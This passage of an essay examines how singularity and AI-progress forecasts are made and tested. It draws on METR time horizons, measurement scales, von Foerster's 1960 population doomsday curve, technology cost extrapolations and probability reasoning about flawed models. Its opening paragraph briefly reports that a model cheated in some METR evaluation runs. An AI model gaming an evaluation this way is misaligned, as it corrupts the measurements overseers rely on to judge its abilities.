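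The measurements are poor at this length because few tasks are long enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The November update helps by adding much longer tasks, but as a result the figures in the table come from different sets of tasks.

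The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every task equally shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. But if METR used stronger testers for its harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

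The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon passing through this range would grow unusually fast even if the AI were improving at a steady pace. The AI 2027 model starts within this range, at 15 minutes, so some of the acceleration its makers saw in the data may have come from the scale.

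The forecast fares differently on another measure. Mowshowitz compares METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed with the AI 2027 scenario, and judges that reality is several months ahead. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The same tests apply to that date, which depends on assuming a curve in which each speed-up produces the next.

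### The same progress on different scales

As Elo ratings have already shown, the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The chance of winning has a different shape again. Suppose a program starts 400 Elo points below a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its results are:

| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
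|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve, although all three columns describe the same games.

A change of scale can create a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure a machine's reliability. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10 percent of its working hours, and its developers reduce this by one percentage point a year. The mean time between mistakes starts at 10 hours and reaches 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and 1,000 a little over ten months after that. After ten years it becomes infinite. A growth exponent of 2 produces this kind of curve, but the share of hours without a mistake has only risen in a straight line from 90 percent to 100.

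Ord calls the infinite time between failures a coordinate singularity, borrowing the term from physics. When Karl Schwarzschild first described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations had a singularity at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates he used and would disappear in others.

He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. If it became infinite, AI systems could reliably do the *kinds* of tasks in METR's collection at any length, but they might still lack creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples or to keep learning on the job. Other systems could be far more capable, solving harder problems with less computing. So even if the horizon became infinite in December 2028, as AI 2027's faster curve predicts, that would not mean unlimited intelligence. It also would not necessarily set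 off an intelligence explosion, which needs shorter generation times, because the horizon measures how long a task an AI can complete, not how fast it works.

### What survives a change of measure

Taking the logarithm of a measure can change whether its growth is exponential, but not whether it has a singularity. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, because if A becomes infinite on a certain date, log A becomes infinite on the same date, though much less steeply. An assessor asking only about a singularity therefore doesn't have to decide whether Elo points or odds are the right scale for chess.

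This holds for the whole curve, but forecasters measure only part of it. With p at 1.1, for example, the growth equation leads to a singularity. A researcher who tracks A finds a growth exponent of 1.1 throughout. One who tracks the natural logarithm of A finds a local exponent below 1 until A reaches about 22,000, and above 1 after that. Until then, the second researcher's data seem to count against a singularity, even though both researchers are measuring the same system. It is therefore worth calculating the exponent on more than one scale before treating it as evidence.

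Dissimilar measures can diverge completely. A percentage score can't pass 100 however capable the systems become, so you can't infer from a score levelling off near the top whether progress has slowed. A narrow measure can also rise without limit while a broader one stalls. Ord thinks this could happen with computing efficiency, since even unlimited computing might not teach an AI to do well on tasks where nobody can check its answers automatically.

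METR's November update contains some evidence of such a gap. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One set of results can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly or only started from further behind. But most singularity forecasts use "superintelligence" to include judgement, so a forecaster who dates it from time horizons needs some reason to think that judgement will improve along with them. METR could test this by giving the same judgement tasks to each new generation of models.

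## Checking how earlier extrapolations turned out

Most singularity forecasts give dates that are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet, but older forecasts made by similar methods can show how such methods fail. The closest match is a forecast of human population. In 1960, three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is about eight billion.

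### A population curve that reaches infinity

In the usual population models around 1960, crowding slows growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that humans might be an exception because they communicate and can work together against nature. A large human population might then grow faster per head than a small one. A common explanation is that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

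With N for the number of people, and a and k for constants, they assumed

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

This is the growth equation with a growth exponent of 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k, so N becomes infinite at a finite date. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve of this type that fitted them best. With t for the year, it was

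N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power k is 0.99, so the growth exponent is about 2.01. Because k is close to 1, the population doubles each time roughly half of the remaining time passes. Starting in 1960, the first doubling takes about 34 years, the second 17 and the third 8.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
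|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

For forty years the formula's estimates were never off by more than about 12 percent, and for most of that time they were too low. One critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, had written in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). The formula did eventually fail, but much later than he predicted.

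### When the curve broke

People who have checked the formula give different dates for its failure. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the formula's predictions in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still ahead of them in 1994. Those dates are close, but Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the formula was published.

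Comparing growth rates instead of totals explains the gap of about thirty years:

| Period | Growth per year in the formula | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1975–1990 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2020 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Population grew so fast in the 1960s that it rose well above the formula's predictions. When growth slowed, the predictions took about twenty years to catch up. In 1990, an assessor who compared totals would have found an error of only 6 percent and might have trusted the forecast more as a result. But the forecast depended on growth continuing to accelerate, and growth had been slowing for two decades. Similarly, a new measurement of AI capability may lie close to an accelerating curve even though doubling times have stopped getting shorter.

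Population stopped following von Foerster's curve because people had fewer children. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to do so. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Ideas and food supplies kept growing, but more food no longer led to proportionally more people.

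### Could anyone have seen it coming in 1960?

The population totals gave no sign that the extrapolation would fail. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent, and the population in 1960 was growing faster than the formula predicted. Correcting the formula with the latest figures would have moved the predicted singularity to an earlier date.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their extrapolation by saying that it went only 4 percent beyond their last observation, since it added fewer than 70 years to a record of nearly 2,000. But in their formula, the population doubles not quite five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then six more times between 1958 and the year before the singularity. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date always has most of its doublings near the end, so a forecaster can be close to that date and still far from the levels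 the curve has yet to reach.

Thinking about causes would have helped more. Demographers objected at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This rules out an infinite population, but the doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until 2025, when the formula gives about 120 billion people. A lower cap on growth would have been more useful. For example, if no large population can keep growing by more than 4 percent a year, the formula has to fail by about 2002.

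There was also evidence in birth rates, which had fallen a long way in much of Europe since the nineteenth century, although people had more to eat. A forecaster who knew this could have suspected that the same would happen elsewhere, without knowing when. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals partly to smooth out local fluctuations, but this also hid the countries where the loop had already weakened.

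"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that people would have to cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family, to keep the population constant. It argued that this would take a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Birth rates then halved largely through families' own decisions, although some governments, above all China's, applied pressure.

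### How far the date was a joke

November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the choice of day was a joke, as Cohen told Gibbs. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its stated margin of error is 5.5 years either way, so the singularity could have come at any time from 2021 to 2032.

Even that margin was far too narrow, because it assumes that population would keep following the same type of curve and measures only how well the 24 estimates determine the date under that assumption. By 2020, before the interval began, the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

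It is harder to say whether the forecast itself was serious. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted that he was joking. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that he took for criticism, then hurriedly revised it after learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating as if people will not adapt is hopeless, and to persuade people to limit population growth deliberately.

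According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted, and later population growth does not refute it because the condition didn't hold. A singularity forecast in the same form would be equally safe from refutation if its condition failed, but it would leave open whether the trend will continue, which is what most readers care about.

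### Fitting the curve again

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with population data up to 2023, but plotted 1/N instead of N. If population follows a curve like von Foerster's with k equal to 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that, if extended, reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, the data bend away from that line.

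For the period before about 1700, however, Yakovenko finds a slower curve, which would not become infinite until 3130. This contradicts the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. If Yakovenko is right, a careful forecaster in Elizabeth's time would probably have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Growth sped up roughly fourfold around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

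Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, propose testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law would have survived most such changes, as long as technological civilisation and perhaps free markets continued. The population curve is weak evidence of a general law because it depends more on historical accidents. If Europe had had little coal, growth might not have sped up when it did, and the predicted singularity date would have been quite different.

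Different dates also fit the same data. Yakovenko describes a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, which fitted data up to 2000 using singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three gave decent fits, with k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. His curve fits three centuries of data well, but its forecast looks implausible. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, and at the recent growth of about 70 million a year it would pass 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025. After 2030, his curve falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. That is an average loss of 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million people now die each year, so births would almost have to stop, or deaths rise steeply. The United Nations, which works from birth and death rates, expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko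 says that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, but the symmetrical fall comes from the formula he chose rather than from anything known about families.

### What cost curves show about ordinary trends

To find out how often extrapolations fail, someone has to make many forecasts by a fixed rule and count the errors, because one famous failure is little evidence. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They pretended to be at some past date, used the previous few years of data to estimate how fast the cost was falling, and assumed that it would keep falling at the same percentage rate. They compared each forecast with the actual cost. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts, for up to 20 years ahead.

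They measured errors in the logarithm of cost, so that being too high by a factor of two counts the same as being too low by a factor of two. If a forecast looks τ years ahead and uses m yearly changes to estimate the trend, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from unpredictable yearly shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, an error that repeats every year. For a 20-year forecast from 5 yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from the trend estimate. With 33 yearly changes, they are 20 and about 12.

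Solar panels had 33 years of data, and their cost had fallen by about 10 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond's full formula, which also allows for one year's shock carrying over into the next, gives these errors for solar panels:

| Years ahead | Expected cost (today = 1) | Typical error | 95% of outcomes lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | a factor of 1.2 | a factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.61 | a factor of 1.6 | a factor of 2.5 |
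| 10 | 0.37 | a factor of 2.1 | a factor of 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | a factor of 3.2 | a factor of 9.6 |

A forecaster can say with some confidence that solar panels will be cheaper in ten years, but the typical error in a ten-year forecast is about as large as seven years of price declines. Forecasting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

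The errors had no clear direction for forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data. Human experts did worse in at least one case, underestimating the cost of nuclear power in the United States by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Researchers disagree about how quickly forecasts get worse. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier study in which the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with time, so doubling the forecast period quadruples the logarithmic error. In the table for solar panels, the logarithmic error at 20 years is only 1.6 times the error at 10 years.

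AI costs are probably harder to forecast than solar costs, because technologies that improved faster also strayed further from their trends. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the collection, with its cost falling by 57 percent a year. Tadepalli's estimate implies a similar fall, 60 percent a year, in the computing needed to reach a given AI performance. In a typical year, the cost of sequencing missed its trend by a factor of 2.3.

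Checking a forecast against a second model is less of a safeguard than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that assume costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, with forecasts that assume costs fall as total production grows, as in Wright's law. In the great majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. If two AI forecasts fit different curves to the same recent history, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one forecast alone.

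These results support extrapolation over a decade or so for technologies with steady exponential trends. They don't test singularity forecasts directly, because none of the extrapolations studied assumed that progress would accelerate.

### Early predictions of AI were too early

Early predictions about AI were too optimistic. The 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Good's guess that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was also too early.

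Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous AI predictions and summarised their earlier work on predictions of when AI would arrive. The predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging, and experts' predictions were no better than those of non-experts. Forecasters rarely find out quickly whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

A reader at the time could not easily have identified the better forecasters. Armstrong and colleagues judge the Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available because leading scientists in the field wrote it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised AI researchers, was much more accurate about the problems they would face.

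Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the results were surprisingly good. Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate, though, so a forecaster's account of his successes can't replace an outside check. The volunteers could also only assess predictions whose dates had passed, so they couldn't test his forecast of a singularity in 2045.

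Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models generally beat expert judgement. This favours forecasters who extend a measured trend over those who only name a year. But von Foerster also used a model, and it failed because it left something out.

### Recent predictions of AI were too late

The errors have mostly gone the other way since 2022. That year the Forecasting Research Institute held a large prediction tournament for experts and for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

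One surprise of this kind proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen. But other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 article, Fortnow greatly overestimated how far AI was from checking his proofs, and Cotra's January 2026 guess for the longest METR time horizon at the end of that year was already too low by November.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved. When Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision can hardly explain such a large rise.

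A forecaster who expected steady gains of ten percentage points a year would have predicted about 17 percent for September 2026. Such a forecast goes wrong mainly because it measures progress in percentage points instead of odds. The odds of solving a problem went from about 19 to 1 against to 41 to 1 in favour, a nearly 800-fold improvement in 14 months. If those odds grew at a steady percentage rate, the system would have scored between 20 and 80 percent for just under six of those months. Scores on a test can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise steeply within a few months, even if the underlying progress is smooth.

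Not every recent forecast was too slow. The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their median dates later. The early optimists and the recent pessimists were mostly predicting different things, so averaging their errors doesn't show that forecasters are about right overall. The Dartmouth scientists and Good were predicting general ability, while the tournament question and FrontierMath concern problems with answers that people or computers can check. Recent underestimates are good evidence that AI will solve the next mathematics test sooner than most people expect, but weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

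### Which forecasts people remember

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. Von Foerster's paper is famous partly because of its absurd date, and a duller paper with the same equation might have been forgotten. Moore's law is famous because it held for so long. A critic could compile a long list of failures like von Foerster's, and an enthusiast could compile a long list of successes like Moore's, but neither list would show how often extrapolations succeed.

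Lists of past doomsday predictions also cannot include a correct one in which everyone died, because nobody would be left to add it. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and says the list is probably far from complete, but even a complete list would have this gap. The failure of all such predictions so far is therefore weak evidence against the next one. The better reason to dismiss most of them is that they had no good argument behind them.

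Farmer and Lafond's approach is much fairer, but it is also selective. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They reasonably wanted to study improving technologies, but they used the whole record to decide which ones were improving. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to drop nuclear power. The remaining 53 technologies are also an odd sample for judging AI, since 39 of them are chemicals or metals.

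Tournaments avoid most of these problems because the organisers choose the questions and record the forecasts before anyone knows the results. But they are recent. The 2022 tournament can show how forecasters did over only three years of AI progress, and judging a forecast for 2045 requires a record of about twenty years.

No past case includes a superintelligence. People did nearly all the work behind the cost curves, so the record only shows how far trends driven by human work tend to depart from their extrapolations.

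The population forecast most resembles a singularity forecast, because it also described a loop in which growth supplied the means for more growth. People had new ideas, the ideas increased the food supply, and the extra food allowed more people to live. The loop weakened when parents stopped using extra resources to have more children. AI systems don't make that choice, and a company with more money can run more copies of them, so the failure of the population forecast is only weak evidence that an AI loop would fail for the same reason. But companies, investors and governments still decide how many computers to build and what research to allow. A forecaster who extends only the curve of AI capability, as von Foerster did with world population, will not see those decisions change until growth has already slowed.

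## Setting a probability when the model may be wrong

A forecaster who has chosen a growth equation and a range for each input can calculate a probability of explosive progress, but the reliability of that probability depends on the equation. Von Foerster's margin of error, for example, left out the chance that population would stop following his type of curve. To allow for that chance, an assessor also needs to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely explosive progress would be if it is.

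### Allowing for a flawed model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine these estimates with a formula from basic probability theory. If X is the event in question, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that", and a model is sound if the argument behind it has no serious flaw.

Suppose a model gives explosive progress a probability of 60 percent. If you think there is a 50 percent chance that the model is sound, and you would put the probability at 10 percent if it isn't, your own probability should be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

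The 10 percent is usually the hardest figure to defend. If you know nothing about what happens when the model fails, that figure could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and your answer could be anything from 30 to 80 percent. The table shows the results for a model that gives 60 percent.

| Chance that the model is sound | You would say 10% if it is unsound | You would say 80% if it is unsound | You can say nothing if it is unsound |
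|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 62% | 54–64% |
| 50% | 35% | 70% | 30–80% |
| 20% | 20% | 76% | 12–92% |

Doubting the model widens the range in both directions. It lowers the probability only if you think explosive progress is less likely when the model is wrong than when it is right. A critic who concludes "there will be no singularity" from "this model is unreliable" assumes, without arguing for it, that a singularity is unlikely if the model is wrong.

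Considering how the model might fail helps in choosing that figure. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that it omits something that slows progress, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, and a 15 percent chance that it omits something that speeds progress up, such as machines that also accelerate chip making. If the chance of explosive progress is 5 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second, the total chance is 42 percent.

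The formula changes extreme probabilities the most. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

They also describe a real case, the safety argument for an American particle collider. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because the Earth and Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. After it had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that nobody could ever observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, but experts had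 unknowingly relied on a flawed argument for years.

Very confident singularity forecasts and very confident dismissals both need to be adjusted for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose you give an argument a 90 percent chance of being sound, and would put explosive progress at 20 percent if it isn't. If the argument makes explosive progress 99.9 percent likely, your overall estimate should be about 92 percent. If it makes explosive progress 0.1 percent likely, your overall estimate should be about 2 percent, roughly twenty times the argument's own figure.

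### How to estimate the chance of a flaw

A single estimate of the probability that a model is sound is little more than a guess, so Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of its theory. He calculated that the planet had taken 20 to 40 million years to cool, but nobody knew yet that radioactive decay keeps heating it. The predicted yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test failed because of its model. The designers understood the physics but neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. This case is relevant to physicists who look for a missing damping term, because the missing term here made the explosion bigger.

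Calculation errors are more common than most people expect. Hospital studies suggest that staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on them. The AI 2027 forecasters found a bug that moved one of their median dates by nine months.

For a singularity forecast, the theory might be that progress depends on effort in the same way whether machines or people do the research. The model would add a functional form and a list of causes. If you give the theory an 80 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 70 percent chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 90 percent chance of being correct, the forecast has about a 50 percent chance of being sound.

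Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate for the question, which is a weaker requirement than being correct. Solomonoff's equation can't be correct, since it reaches infinity, but it might be adequate for predicting hundredfold growth. You can therefore give the same model a 50 percent chance of being adequate for one forecast and a 5 percent chance for another.

A second model can narrow the range if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent models both give 60 percent and each has a 50 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 25 percent, and the range shrinks from 30–80 percent to 45–70 percent. But if the second model would be unsound in nine out of ten cases where the first is, the range shrinks only to 33–78 percent. Two curves fitted to the same few years of AI progress are probably closer to this second case.

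### Nielsen's three steps

Michael Nielsen, who had commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998, later tried to work out which probabilities are defensible at all. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* he divides Vinge's scenario into three steps:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers with at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and soon far surpass people.
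- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

He assumes that C can't happen without B, or B without A. The probability of the singularity is then P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

Nielsen asks how high or low someone could set each probability without claiming to know more than anyone does, rather than arguing for particular values. For A, he allows 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who chose 0.01 would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from what computers do, and Nielsen doesn't believe anyone has one. Someone who chose 0.99 would be overlooking unknown obstacles and the chance that civilisation suffers a major setback. Nielsen allows the same range for B, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C.

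Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70 percent. Nielsen regards both results as extreme because they require the most sceptical or most enthusiastic view at every step. His ranges for a more moderate person are 0.2 to 0.8 for A and B and 0.3 to 0.8 for C, which give a probability of roughly 1 to 50 percent.

One commenter worried that this method would give a respectable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot circling Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, engineers control their weight tightly, and a hidden teapot would have affected their steering. We can give the teapot a very low probability because we know a lot about how it would have to get there. A critic who wants to put step B at one in a thousand needs comparable knowledge of some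 obstacle to self-improvement.

Nielsen published the essay before his 2011 book, and someone who repeated the exercise now would probably choose a higher value for A. With A at 0.95 and his other ranges unchanged, the result is about 2 to 77 percent. This raises the lower end almost tenfold but hardly changes the upper end. Most of the remaining disagreement is about returns to research (step B), where his range covers a factor of nine. Recent progress in AI has therefore made the sceptic's 0.2 percent hard to defend, but it hasn't settled how likely a singularity is.

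### How multiplying steps can mislead

Nielsen's formula is correct, but people often choose bad numbers for formulas like it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so at most a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

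Silver knew that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. That is hard in practice, because you have to imagine how much those successes would have changed your view of the world. If Trump had already won four times, Silver's whole picture of the voters would probably have been wrong.

The steps to a singularity may depend on one another in the same way. Suppose there are six steps, and you think AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. Each step has a 90 percent chance if automation is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard, so each has a 50 percent chance overall. Treating the steps as independent gives a probability of 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent, that all six happen. But if automation is easy, that probability is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. Since there is a 50 percent chance that automation is easy, the overall probability is about 27 percent, 17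 times the estimate that assumes independence.

The number of steps can also affect the answer when it shouldn't. A commenter on Nielsen's essay suggested adding a step between B and C, in which the machines take an interest in the physical world instead of withdrawing into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one. The commenter answered that if you gave each new step the usual 0.2 to 0.9, the range for going from B to C would become 0.04 to 0.81. Both were right, since splitting a step doesn't change the true probability of going from B to C, but anyone reluctant to give a step 95 percent will reach a lower answer each time they split one.

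Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also misleads when it leaves out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention. Another commenter told Nielsen that the world could change enormously without step B, because machines of human intelligence could still run faster than people and be copied as easily as other software. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable.

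With probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, the result is 19 percent. If C also has a 30 percent chance when A happens without B, that adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 14 percentage points, for a total of about 34 percent. The extra 14 points are for a transformed world without an intelligence explosion, so the assessor has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a singularity.

Listing many routes can produce the opposite error, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. If someone names ten routes to a singularity and gives each a 10 percent chance, adding those chances makes a singularity look certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads there is about 65 percent. If each route's true chance is only 5 percent, that falls to about 40 percent.

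Arbital quotes Yudkowsky as calling the multiplication of probabilities across stages "a doomed methodology". This seems too strong to me, since the stages show where two people disagree. But I would check the later estimates by imagining that the earlier stages happened last year and asking what odds I would now accept on the next one.

### Who has the burden of proof

The formula for a doubtful model requires a probability of explosive progress if the model fails. When people know nothing about how it fails, they tend to rely on their initial view of how plausible such growth is, and these views differ.

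Thorstad considers an intelligence explosion improbable at the outset, so he puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. He thinks we should give it little credence until they offer many excellent reasons. He says it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

The starting probability can matter more than the evidence. Suppose you give explosive growth a 1 percent chance, then learn something ten times as likely if growth will explode as if it won't. Your odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9 percent. If you had started at 20 percent, the same evidence would have taken you to about 71 percent. So two people can agree about all the data on AI research and still make very different forecasts.

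Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had already examined where such starting points come from. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he says his own first reaction to these forecasts was that they were too wild. He thinks people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, if someone says their startup will be the next Google, you think of the huge number of startups that won't be.

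For AI, the probability depends heavily on the comparison you choose. Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. If humanity's past and future together last 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. To get from one in 1,000 to Karnofsky's figure, the evidence would have to be roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. He concedes that this leaves a burden of proof, though he lists many ways our century is already unusual.

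Another comparison uses only how long people have tried to build general AI and how much effort they have put in. They started in about 1956, so the next few decades may account for a large share of all the effort made by then. Success in that period would be unlikely if people had already been failing for thousands of years. A report that Karnofsky cites used this method to estimate an 8 percent chance of general AI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's own figure for 2100 was about two thirds. Moving from 20 percent to two thirds requires evidence that is only eight times as likely if general AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. This method doesn't estimate how fast progress would be after general AI arrives.

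Forecasts of how fast change will come are usually compared with past economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, so explosive growth, which economists often define as more than 30 percent a year, looks bizarre. Karnofsky finds that reaction reasonable, and it makes him more sceptical of forecasts for the near future. But he points out that steady growth is recent and can't last forever. Even at 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 10^69 times its present size after 80 centuries. Treating steady growth as the default is therefore also an assumption about the future.

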